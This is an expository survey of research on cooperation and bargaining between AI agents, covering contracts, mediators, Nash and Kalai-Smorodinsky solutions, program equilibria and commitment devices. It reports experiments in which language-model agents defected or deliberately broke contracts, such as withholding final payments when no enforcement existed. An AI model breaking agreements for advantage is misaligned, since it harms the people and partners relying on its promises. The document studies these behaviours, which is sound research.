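Experiments with AI agents help to separate problems of understanding from problems of incentive, although none of those described here pairs agents known to have different concepts of a contract's terms. The earliest came from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The programs could agree to payments that depended on what each one did, and software made the transfers. Usually the researchers fixed the form of the contract and the programs chose only the size of the payment.

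Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Get It Cooperating*, gave contracts of this kind to agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents' combined reward rose from 20 to 60. In a game where players decide how much to pay into a common fund, it rose from 60 to 84. In Harvest, where picking too many apples stops them growing back, it rose by 33 per cent. But the agents in Harvest did worse when they could choose whom to contract with and for how long. Yan and colleagues concluded that this wider choice was too complex for the models of the time.

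*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation by having six language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose both players sign a contract that makes anyone who defects pay the other player 2. Each player then gets 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, whatever the other player does, so cooperating is the better choice.

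They also tested mediators, to which a player can hand over its decision. A mediator could announce that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player that delegates alone. An agent can then delegate without risk of exploitation. Each agent proposed a contract in the contract tests and a plan for the mediator in the mediator tests. All the agents then voted on which proposal to use.

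The table gives average scores on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common in the population.

| Arrangement | Average score | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners' history | 0.23 | not calculated |
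| Reputation, with partners' own history | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repeated games with one partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any of these arrangements, the recent models almost always defected. They had the complete rules and payoffs, so they failed to cooperate mainly because of their incentives. Contracts changed those incentives and removed most of the loss. The remaining loss seems to come more from poor understanding. In one game, a player must decide whether to trust another with an investment. For most models, only 50 to 67 per cent of the contracts they proposed in this game would have made cooperation stable. GPT-4o (the oldest model) and the small Qwen model often failed to delegate to a mediator when they should have. The remaining loss nearly disappeared as weaker players became rarer in the simulation.

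In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts did well because they make the change in incentives explicit, whereas an agent has to interpret a record of past behaviour. He cautions that the experiment compared particular versions of each arrangement, so other designs could produce a different ranking. The comparison also leaves out the hardest part of the reservoir problem, because the software tracked every move and made every payment, and no agent could do the equivalent of cooling the sensor.

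A mediator can also help before the agents meet. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz consider two owners who must choose a format for their agents' messages. The first prefers ordinary language, and the second prefers a structured code because its model is weaker. If both choose language, the first gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose code, these payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, each gets −2. Suppose a mediator promises a bonus of 8 to either owner who chooses language when the other chooses code. Language is then the better choice for each owner whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never pays. This works only if both owners believe the mediator would pay.

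### Contracts in words and in code

Software can execute a contract directly only if someone has turned it into code. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares, and each move uses a chip of the matching colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so on some boards neither can finish without the other's help. They can promise to supply chips for each other's moves, but they can break those promises. Each of six language models played against a copy of itself, so both players had the same concepts.

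Before moving, the players could also negotiate a binding contract about who would pay for which squares. In one version, a separate model turned the agreement into code that transferred the chips automatically. In the other, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and a judge model read the negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move. On boards where each player needed the other, both players finished in 79 per cent of games with coded contracts, 61 per cent with no contract and 46 per cent with contracts in ordinary language.

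Players with ordinary-language contracts seem to have understood the individual promises but misjudged what the contract left out. The evidence doesn't point to ambiguous wording as the cause. The judge was highly accurate, and both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player. Each player needed help with two squares, so most pairs still had to trade after signing. Players with coded contracts made an average of 1.4 further deals per game, compared with 0.7 for players with ordinary-language contracts. When these players refused a trade, they cited the contract 94 per cent of the time, even though it was often not enough to get them to the goal.

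Without a contract, players failed to honour 32 per cent of their promises to pay for a partner's move. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for a small Qwen model. These figures don't separate failures caused by incentives from failures caused by misunderstanding, because some players had run out of chips.

### Contracts that agents can break

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) comes closest to separating the two. In its simulation, a customer and a caterer negotiate a contract in ordinary language and then carry it out over eleven weeks, though nothing forces either side to keep it. Both can see the payments and deliveries, but only the caterer can see its stock, ingredient prices and spoilage.

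Three models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. Sajja and Zimmermann used a language model to translate the final contracts into prices, quantities, dates and a few kinds of contingency clause, and a manual check found no errors. The vocabulary was therefore clear enough, but the models often misjudged whether a contract would benefit them. About 15 per cent of the contracts left at least one side worse off, on average, than no deal. In one environment with very unpredictable suppliers, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides. Maskin and Tirole's theorem assumes that parties can forecast their payoffs, which Maskin concedes may be too much to expect, and these models often couldn't do so even for a catering contract.

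To study performance separately, Sajja and Zimmermann gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and a partner program that kept to the contract until the model broke it. When the models played the caterer, Gemini broke the contract in 16 per cent of games, GPT in 29 per cent and Claude in 42 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for a program designed to comply. As the customer, GPT broke it in 90 per cent of games, typically by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived.

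The models broke contracts about as often when compliance was possible 95 per cent of the time as when it was possible 55 per cent of the time, so difficult terms don't explain these breaches. A preliminary analysis of their written reasoning, aided by a language model, classed 94 per cent of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56 per cent of caterers'. This fits the two roles, since a customer only has to pay, while a caterer has to plan around spoilage and changing prices and so can fail through bad planning as well as by choice. In one game, a Claude caterer delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then deliberately stopped.

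The last payment is a term the parties can describe and observe, and a court could easily verify it. GPT withheld it because the simulation had no court and no further dealings to protect. When Sajja and Zimmermann told the models not to break contracts first, or told them they would deal with the same partner again, the rate of such breaches fell to between 3 and 13 per cent. The models' profits fell too, and caterers given both instructions earned much less than the program designed to comply. An owner who cares only about profit therefore has a reason to omit such instructions.

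## Do shared concepts tell agents how to divide the gains?

Suppose Alice and Bob have translated every term they need, and an enforcer can check all of them. They still have to choose among the deals that both prefer to no deal. Economists have proposed several rules for this choice, and the two best known can lead to different deals even when the agents agree on all the facts.

### The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

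Alice and Bob are negotiating a package that covers the reservoir's temperature limit, maintenance and payments. The pair (6, 8) means that Alice gains 6 compared with having no deal, and Bob gains 8. Each agent has its own scale, so 8 for Bob isn't necessarily more than 6 for Alice. The best available packages lie on two line segments, one from (0, 8) to (6, 8) and the other from (6, 8) to (10, 0). Anything below those lines is also possible, down to no deal at (0, 0).

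The Nash solution is the deal with the largest product of gains. Here it is (6, 8), where the product is 48. Raising Alice's gain to 7 would cut Bob's to 6 and the product to 42.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives a different solution from different axioms. This solution starts from the most each agent could gain without leaving the other worse off than no deal, which is 10 for Alice and 8 for Bob. It then gives both agents the largest possible equal fraction of their maximum. Here the fraction is 5/7, and the deal is about (7.14, 5.71). Alice prefers this deal and Bob prefers Nash's.

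Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, sets out three axioms that both solutions satisfy. No other available deal may be better for both agents. If their positions are symmetric, they must gain equally. And rescaling an agent's payoffs must not change which deal the rule picks. The two solutions differ on a fourth axiom:

- **Independence (Nash):** if some deals become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the choice stays the same.
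- **Monotonicity (Kalai-Smorodinsky):** if one agent's maximum stays the same, and the other agent can now get at least as much as before at every payoff for the first, the other agent must not end up with less.

Independence leads to (6, 8). If the set of deals were larger, bounded by a straight line from (0, 16) to (12, 0), counting Alice's gains in units of 12 and Bob's in units of 16 would make their positions symmetric. Each would then have to get half of its maximum, which gives (6, 8). This larger set contains every deal that is actually available, including (6, 8), so by independence, removing the unavailable deals doesn't change the solution.

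The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution violates independence. Suppose a regulation bans every deal that gives Alice more than 7.5. Neither rule would have chosen any of those deals, but banning them lowers Alice's maximum from 10 to 7.5. The solution then moves from (7.14, 5.71), which is still available, to about (6.52, 6.96), so Alice gets less.

Nash's solution violates monotonicity. Suppose Bob can buy cheaper cooling equipment that makes a deal of (10, 7) possible, along with mixtures of that deal and the old ones. For every payoff to Alice, Bob can now get at least as much as before. Yet the Nash solution moves to (10, 7), which lowers Bob's payoff by 1 and gives him a reason not to buy the equipment. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (9.05, 7.24), and both agents gain.

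No rule satisfies all five axioms. Nash's solution is the only one that satisfies the three shared axioms and independence, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's is the only one that satisfies the three shared axioms and monotonicity. The agents could compromise between the two solutions, but they would have to agree on the compromise too. Rachmilevitch describes a family of rules, due to Joel Sobel, that includes both solutions. In the reservoir example, every deal between (6, 8) and (7.14, 5.71) is the outcome of some rule in the family.

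Further requirements don't necessarily narrow the range. Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, points out that Nash's axioms give different results when the parties think about sacrifices from an ideal instead of gains over no deal. He shows that any solution that is the same from both perspectives must lie between two limits. For Alice and Bob, those limits are (6, 8) and (7.14, 5.71), so the whole disputed range remains.

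Alice and Bob can each state both rules, calculate both deals and explain both sets of axioms. Even with a perfect translation between their concepts of fairness, they would disagree, because having the concept of Nash fairness doesn't commit an agent to acting on it.

### The case for convergence

Agents might still settle on one rule because it is the obvious choice. A focal point, or Schelling point (after the economist Thomas Schelling), is an option that people choose because each expects the others to find it obvious. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026) gives the example of two people who have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow but can't contact each other to choose a time and place. Most would probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. They would be more confident if both knew that the phone network was down, since each would then know that the other was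 guessing too.

Critch applies this idea to moral questions by imagining a survey that asks members of a vast range of civilisations whether something is good or bad. They can't confer, and it is common knowledge that all of them are trying to give the most common answer. Critch calls the thing Schelling-good if that answer is "good".

One of Critch's examples is trade that benefits everyone involved. One can argue briefly that such trade helps a civilisation survive and grow because it helps its parts do so. It is hard to argue as simply that such trade is bad. Respondents would notice this difference and expect others to notice it, so even a slight initial lean towards "good" would grow as each took account of the others' reasoning. Critch also considers it Schelling-good to prefer bargaining and consent over seizing resources.

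These answers would get Alice and Bob to negotiate, but they don't favour either deal, because both are mutually beneficial. Alice and Bob could extend the method by asking which deal is fairer. Critch argues that exact ties are very unlikely, so one answer would almost certainly be more common. But Alice and Bob would have to work out which, and he accepts that simple arguments can lead to the wrong answer when most respondents have complicated reasons.

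Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, argues for the Nash solution. He studies agents in distant parts of the universe that can't communicate but might cooperate because they reason alike. Such agents need a rule that each can expect the others to find. Maximising a product is simple, and several sets of plausible axioms lead to it. On Google Scholar, Treutlein also found more than ten times as many papers on Nash bargaining as on the Kalai-Smorodinsky version. He concedes that this may be partly because Nash is famous and his solution came first. Language models learn from human writing, so that fame could itself help make Nash's solution the focal one for them.

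A stronger argument is that self-interested haggling can lead to the Nash solution without appealing to fairness. In a model by Ariel Rubinstein, two parties take turns making offers. Suppose each refusal carries a 5 per cent risk that the talks collapse. Alice does best to open with (6.2, 7.6). Bob could refuse and propose (6, 8) in the next round, but a 95 per cent chance of getting 8 is worth only 7.6. Alice would accept (6, 8) in that round, because waiting another turn for 6.2 is worth 5.89. If the risk is 1 per cent, she opens with (6.04, 7.92), and as the risk approaches zero, the deal approaches (6, 8). If Alice opened with (7.14, 5.71), Bob would refuse and wait for his turn. The model assumes that both know each other's payoffs and that neither can commit to rejecting a deal it would prefer to waiting.

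Treutlein also prefers the Nash solution when several parties share a goal. If two of three parties want the same thing, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides a fixed gain equally between the two goals, while Nash's gives the shared goal two-thirds. AI agents are easy to copy, so Nash's division may seem less fair for them than for people. If Alice's owner ran a second copy of her that counted as a separate party, the product that Nash's rule maximises would include her payoff twice, and the solution would move from (6, 8) to about (6.67, 6.67). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would not change. Agents using Nash's rule would therefore need to agree on who counts as a party.

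A third argument for convergence comes from psychology. Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot?*, argues that people constantly engage in virtual bargaining. They imagine what they would agree to if they could negotiate, and then each plays their part in that agreement.

Chater describes experiments in which one player sees what is inside three boxes and can mark one of them with a token. The second player then decides which boxes to open. Both gain if an opened box contains a banana and lose if it contains a scorpion. When there is one banana, the first player marks it. When both know there are two bananas and one scorpion, the first player typically switches to marking the scorpion, because the second can then open the other two boxes. Players do this immediately, with partners they have never met. If the second player may open only one box, the first goes back to marking a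 banana. Players reach these conventions without discussion because it is clear what they would have agreed.

### When the parties want different answers

The players in these examples want the same thing. The friends in Paris don't care where they meet, and both players want the bananas. But Alice and Bob each prefer a different deal.

Chater writes that a machine capable of virtual bargaining would need a better theory of bargaining than game theory now offers, and that it must reach the same imagined bargain as its partner even when their interests conflict. If Alice imagines a negotiation ending at (7.14, 5.71) and Bob imagines one ending at (6, 8), their actions will clash. They can also use only common knowledge, which may not include how much each values the deal. Chater adds that two enemies playing the banana game would both understand what a token was supposed to mean, but the player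 placing it would do best to place it at random, and the other to ignore it.

Still, focal points can work even when agents don't fully share the same aims. Suppose Alice and Bob each make a single demand. If the demands are compatible, each gets what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. The table shows the payoffs, with Alice's first.

| | Bob demands 5.71 | Bob demands 8 |
|---|---|---|
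| Alice demands 6 | 6, 5.71 | 6, 8 |
| Alice demands 7.14 | 7.14, 5.71 | 0, 0 |

This has the structure of Chicken, and both solutions are equilibria. Alice does better to ask for 6 if she thinks there is more than a 16 per cent chance that Bob will demand 8, and Bob does better to ask for 5.71 if he thinks there is more than a 29 per cent chance that Alice will demand 7.14. The agents can therefore coordinate on a rule that isn't overwhelmingly obvious. If each thinks the other will probably follow Nash, following it is in Alice's interest as well as Bob's.

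With the same figures, each agent would try to influence what the other expects. Alice gains by convincing Bob that she is at least 29 per cent likely to insist on 7.14, and Bob has a similar incentive, so each might try to lock in its own rule first. Each also has a motive to find the arguments for its own rule more obvious. If neither rule stands out, there is a third equilibrium in which both agents randomise. Talks then fail about 5 per cent of the time, and the agents average 6 and 5.71.

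Critch's thought experiment assumes that agents are trying to give the same answers, but he doesn't claim that real agents do this. He separates recognising a norm from following it. He recalls communities where everyone would have known that the expected answer to "is premarital sex good or bad?" was "bad", although most people were having it. Similarly, Alice could recognise Nash's rule as the focal one and still demand 7.14.

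The focal answer also depends on who is asked. One reader of Critch's essay, who had lived in Paris for most of their life, thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame. The reader then asked Google's Gemini, which chose the Eiffel Tower when asked in English and the square when asked in French. Another reader imagined a civilisation of countless agents that all serve one central mind and freely shut one another down to reuse their resources, and which might therefore never develop a norm against stealing. Agents built for different purposes could likewise differ over which arguments about fairness seem simple.

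Experiments with people show that parties can understand an offer in the same way and still judge it differently. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of some money, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* compares two groups of players. Everyone knew what the money was, but the groups differed in how much they would give up to punish an unfair offer. Among Kenyan farmers, almost half rejected offers of 30 per cent.

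### Sets of acceptable deals

If agents can't agree on a fair deal, they might still accept some deals that both consider imperfect. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an agent should accept less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than it would from the fair deal. In his example, two agents would each get 8 without cooperating, and one of them considers (12, 12) fair. That agent should refuse (11, 13), because accepting it would reward the other for claiming a different idea of fairness. It can safely accept (10, 11), which leaves both worse off than (12, 12) but better off than (8, 8).

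Stuart Armstrong replied with a simpler formula, in which each agent gets what the other considers its fair share. Alice's rule gives Bob 5.71, and Bob's rule gives Alice 6, so the outcome is (6, 5.71). This is much better than no deal, although Bob could get 8 without reducing Alice's payoff. Neither agent can gain by exaggerating its claims, because each one's payoff depends only on the other's rule.

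For the same reason, an agent loses nothing by exaggerating. If Bob claimed that Alice deserved only 3, she would get 3 and he would still get 5.71. One reader objected that an opponent with the slightest spite could therefore hurt Alice without losing anything. Yudkowsky's version avoids this by making the other side lose a little with each step away from the fair deal.

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalised Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. Alice's fair set would contain every deal that gives Bob at most 5.71, and Bob's would contain every deal that gives Alice at most 6. The best deal that belongs to both sets is again (6, 5.71).

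Researchers have also tried to build this rule into modal agents, programs that read each other's source code and act on what they can prove about each other. Such a program might accept a deal if it can prove that the other program will accept it too. A theorem in logic lets both proofs succeed even though each program's acceptance depends on the other's. The difficulty is making the programs look for the same deal at the same stage of their search. One design assumes both programs know the payoffs, divide the possible deals into the same grid and search the grid in the same order.

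If the programs told each other their fair sets in advance, each could calculate the best deal that appears in both sets and check only that one. But one of the researchers objected to assuming this exchange. A natural ordering of the deals could perhaps serve as a focal point that both programs find independently, but describing a whole fair set could take an unlimited exchange of information that neither program could get from its environment. Knowing the other side's fair set therefore amounts to a large prior agreement.

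Natural latents might help with the grid and its ordering, though nobody has shown this. They are less likely to help with the fair sets. Alice can measure the reservoir's temperature herself, but Bob's fair set is a fact about him, and she can't recover it unless she can inspect his program or has a record of his past deals.

### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Deals like (6, 5.71) may not be available. Suppose Bob proposes (6, 8), and Alice, who considers (7.14, 5.71) fair, can only accept or refuse. If she always accepts such offers, any Bob that can predict her will make them, but if she always refuses, two agents whose ideas of fairness differ only slightly will end up with nothing.

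In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) suggests accepting an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by being unfair. In his example, a responder who thinks $10 should be split equally receives an offer of $4. The proposer would keep $6, so the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than the $5 it would have got from a fair offer.

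In general, Alice accepts with a probability just under F/B, where F is what Bob would get from the deal she considers fair and B is what he would get from his own offer. For the offer of (6, 8), F/B is 5.71/8, or about 0.71. The table shows how this limit changes as Bob's offer moves away from what Alice considers fair.

| Bob's offer (Alice, Bob) | Alice accepts with probability just under | Alice's average gain | Bob's average gain |
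|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 6 | 0.95 | 6.67 | 5.71 |
| 6.5, 7 | 0.82 | 5.31 | 5.71 |
| 6, 8 | 0.71 | 4.29 | 5.71 |

Under Alice's rule, each agent gets on average 71 per cent of what the (6, 8) deal is worth to them, whereas they would get nothing from it if she always refused. Alice gets 1.71 less on average than if she always accepted, and Bob gets 2.29 less. In return, Bob has no reason to offer (6, 8) unless he sincerely thinks it fair. If he proposes (7.14, 5.71) instead, Alice accepts and nothing is lost.

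Bob can follow the same rule. If Alice proposes (7.14, 5.71) and he considers (6, 8) fair, he accepts with a probability just under 6/7.14, or 0.84. On average, Alice then gets about 6 and Bob about 4.80. In both cases the responder falls further short of what it considers fair than the proposer does, so each agent would rather make the offer.

The losses reflect a more general limit. Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can always avoid waste and also give agents no incentive to lie about their preferences. Yudkowsky proposed the rule in response, aiming to waste as little as possible while keeping the incentives sound. He presents it informally and says that no one has derived it from a plausible theory of rational decision.

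The rule needs a larger margin when some responders always accept. Yudkowsky's formula raises F/B to the power 1.01, which lowers Alice's probability of accepting (6, 8) from 0.714 to 0.712. Bob loses only about 0.02 on average by making this offer instead of a fair one. If just one in a hundred agents like Alice always accepts, and Bob can't tell which, the offer becomes profitable. Alice could deter him by refusing more often, but she would also lose more deals with agents that honestly disagree with her.

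People seem to leave a larger margin between what a proposer can expect from a low offer and from an equal split. In one set of results that Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted $5 out of $10 in 96 per cent of cases, $4 in 79 per cent, $3 in 45 per cent and $1 in 20 per cent. A proposer who offered $3 could therefore expect to keep $3.15 on average, compared with $4.80 for an equal split. Yudkowsky suggests that rejecting low offers this often may make sense if some of the people a proposer meets will accept almost anything.

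Alice also has to know what the deals are worth to Bob. Suppose (6, 8) is really worth 10 to him, while the deal she considers fair is still worth 5.71. If she accepts with probability 0.71, he expects about 7.1 and gains from the unfair offer. Bob therefore has a reason to understate how much he likes his own proposals. Shared concepts would let Alice understand his claims about his payoffs, but as in the earlier example of cheap talk, she would still need a reason to believe them.

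The rule deters Bob only if he expects, before making his offer, that Alice will follow it and that her refusals will be final. After she refuses (6, 8), that deal is still better for both of them than no deal, and either agent could propose it again. If Bob can keep proposing it until her random draw comes out in his favour, he will get 8 almost every time.

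## What makes one AI agent's promise credible to another?

Like Alice's rule for refusing unfair offers, any promise that no court or platform enforces works only if the other agent believes it.

Suppose Alice and Bob each promise to hold back their computing load, and they mean exactly the same thing by "hold back". In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each gets 3 if both keep the promise and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that agent gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by breaking the promise whatever the other does, so both run at full load even though they agree on what they promised. Language models that defected in such games seem to have reasoned this way, since Tewolde and colleagues found almost no mention of trust or the common good in the models' written reasoning.

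### Programs that read each other

Alice would have a reason to hold back if Bob's choice depended on hers. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how programs can create this dependence, using a device that two economists had found independently in the 1980s. He called the result a program equilibrium.

1. Alice's owner and Bob's owner each submit a program. They do so at the same time, which sets aside the question of who commits first.
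2. Each program receives the text of the other as input and then outputs either "hold back" or "full load".
3. Both owners submit the same text: "If the other program's text equals mine, hold back. Otherwise, run at full load."
4. The texts match, so both agents hold back and get 3.
5. If Bob's owner submits anything else, Alice's program runs at full load, and Bob gets at most 1. He can't gain by switching, and neither can she.

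The programs only compare characters, so they need no shared concept of temperature, cooling or fairness. But the set-up assumes that "hold back" names the same action for both agents, and that the programs the owners submit are the ones that run.

Tennenholtz also proved which outcomes such programs can sustain. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) state the result in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, an outcome is possible if the players could reach it by choosing independently and each gets at least what it could secure while the others tried to minimise its payoff. Alice and Bob can each secure 1 by running at full load. So a pair of programs could also sustain a lopsided deal in which Bob always holds back and Alice does so half the time, which gives her 3.5 and him 1.5. Program equilibrium can enforce a deal, but it doesn't determine which deal the players choose.

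Matching texts is also a fragile way to cooperate. If Bob's developer adds a space or uses another programming language, the texts differ and both agents run at full load, although their programs follow the same rule. Alice's program could include a list of acceptable texts, but someone would have to write it in advance. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

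### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues studied a program, FairBot, that responds to what the other program does, not how it is written. FairBot searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will hold back when it meets FairBot. If it finds one, it holds back; otherwise, it runs at full load. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because it holds back only when it has proof that the other will too.

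It is much less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's, so the reasoning seems circular, and mutual restraint and mutual full load both look consistent. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question. It says that if arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, then arithmetic can prove P itself. The argument runs as follows.

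1. Let P be the statement that both programs hold back.
2. Suppose P had a proof. Alice's program would find in it a proof that Bob's holds back, so Alice's would hold back. Bob's program would do the same, and P would be true.
3. Anyone can verify step 2 by reading the two programs, and arithmetic can express and prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof.
5. Both programs find the proof, and both hold back.

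The proof depends on what the programs do, so the two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. They can even search for proofs in somewhat different logical systems.

FairBot as described might search forever for a proof. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited computing power. Two FairBots that check only proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if that length is large enough. Levine (2026) lists the required length as an open problem in *Math for AI Safety*. Until someone solves it, engineers won't know how much computing power this kind of trust requires.

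Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, found that some of these programs cooperate when one would expect them to defect, and others do the reverse. One such program is FairBot with the two actions swapped, so it holds back unless it can prove that the other will run at full load. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved that swapping the actions throughout both programs swaps the outcome. Two copies of the swapped program therefore both run at full load, given enough room to search for proofs, even though its rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. When it meets FairBot, it holds back and FairBot runs at full load. Duclaux and colleagues checked these results in Lean.

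Being trustworthy is also not always enough to secure cooperation. FairBot holds back with a program that would hold back whatever anyone did, which Barasz and colleagues considered wasteful. Their PrudentBot also requires proof that the other program would run at full load against one that always runs at full load. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but it takes advantage of an agent whose promise has no conditions.

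### Cooperation by simulation

Cooper and colleagues point out that proofs may be difficult or impossible to find when the other program is a large neural network. Alice could run Bob's program instead and see what it does. But if his program also ran hers, each simulation would start another and neither would finish.

Caspar Oesterheld's solution is a program that holds back with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain holds back and each earlier one copies it, so both agents hold back. An opponent that always runs at full load gets an average of 1.15, far less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Alice occasionally holds back against such an opponent, which lowers her average from 1 to 0.95.

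*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the simulating program and three proof-based programs (FairBot, a close variant of it, and a slightly relaxed PrudentBot) all cooperate with one another. Alice's and Bob's developers would therefore not have to agree on one of these methods. The program that looks for its own text cooperates with none of these four programs.

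Simulation is harder with three or more agents. If each program simulates two others 95 per cent of the time, every run starts 1.9 more on average, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs one shared sequence of random numbers, which makes them stop at the same depth. Their programs can then sustain any outcome that gives each player strictly more than the other players could force it down to. They also proved that without shared randomness, simulation can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's text-matching programs can.

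### Promises about private information

Agents may also fail to agree because one of them knows something it cannot safely reveal. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which one country offers to split a territory with another, whose army may be weak or strong. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little, and a strong opponent goes to war. The second country could let inspectors in to prove its strength, but they would also discover its weak point, which the first country could then attack. So it keeps its secret, and the two countries fight a war that harms both.

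DiGiovanni and Clifton give each player a device that reveals the player's private information only to players whose devices do the same and follow the agreed plan. They prove that these devices can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player, whatever its private information, expects at least as much as it would get if the others punished it while hiding their own information from it. They also prove that every equilibrium has this form. The outcomes include efficient ones that unconditional disclosure sometimes can't reach.

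The devices in that proof recognise one another by identity, which is as fragile as matching texts. A second theorem replaces them with programs that simulate each other. A player can still gain a little by deviating, but if the programs cooperate unconditionally with 1 per cent probability at each stage, the gain is at most about 2 per cent of the game's largest payoff.

Both theorems assume that a player can withhold information but can't fake it. Bob could use such a device to reveal his cooling costs only if Alice is bound not to exploit them, but he would need records she could verify. If he shares his code, she might also read the costs from it. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that both agents place copies of themselves in a sealed computing environment, where the copies inspect each other and report only the agreed outputs. If a copy tries to send out anything else,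 the environment deletes its contents.

### How an AI agent might bind itself

Program games assume that an agent runs the code it has shown. In practice, Bob would have to prove that he does. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys ways advanced AI systems might make their commitments believable. It defines the ability to commit as the ability to give others a model of one's future conduct that matches one's own model of it. The table applies the main approaches to Bob.

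| Approach | What Bob could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Rebuild himself so that Alice can follow how he decides | He may have arranged a way round it beforehand |
| Arbitrator | Let a far more capable system examine his intentions | It may cost more than the deals are worth |
| Network of trust | Ask an agent that both of them trust to vouch for him | Such links depend on shared history or design |
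| Automatic hardware | Install a switch that cuts his power above 21 °C | It can't handle complex terms or surprises |
| Delegation | Hand the decision to another agent with different goals | The delegate may be as opaque as Bob |
| Reputation | Keep promises where future partners can see | Honesty at low stakes may not last at high ones |

An arbitrator would need more than computing power to judge whether an agent will keep its promise. Leskelä notes that although researchers have a complete map of the connections between a worm's 302 neurons, years of work have not explained most of what those neurons do. An arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on an agent's origins and history. Several agents could build the arbitrator together, so that none of them could secretly bias it.

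The only advantage of automatic hardware is that it is easier to understand, but its designers have to foresee every situation in which it should act. The Soviet Union seems to have built a system that could launch nuclear weapons on sensor readings alone, and Leskelä cites cases in the history of deterrence where freak weather nearly led to a launch. The Soviet government also told outsiders little about its system, so the system deterred them less than it could have.

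Delegation works better if the other side can watch the delegate being made. Leskelä suggests training a delegate for a single negotiation while an observer follows the process. DiGiovanni gives related examples, such as a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, or a published specification that commits a model to impartial bargaining and that outsiders can audit. These commitments would bind Bob only partly, so he could settle the details once he knew more about Alice.

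The evidence on reputation among current language models is discouraging. In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in its last game than with one that had no record. Bob has little reason to build a good reputation among agents that respond to it this way.

Leskelä also expects cooperative commitments to be easier to establish than threats, because most of these methods need some effort from the other party, and Alice has no reason to help Bob prove that he means to harm her. Simple automatic devices don't need the other party's help.

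### Language models that play with visible code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. They used 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model had to predict whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the programs had no comments or informative class names, and 84 per cent of the time when every name was scrambled. Models made more mistakes on programs that acted at random.

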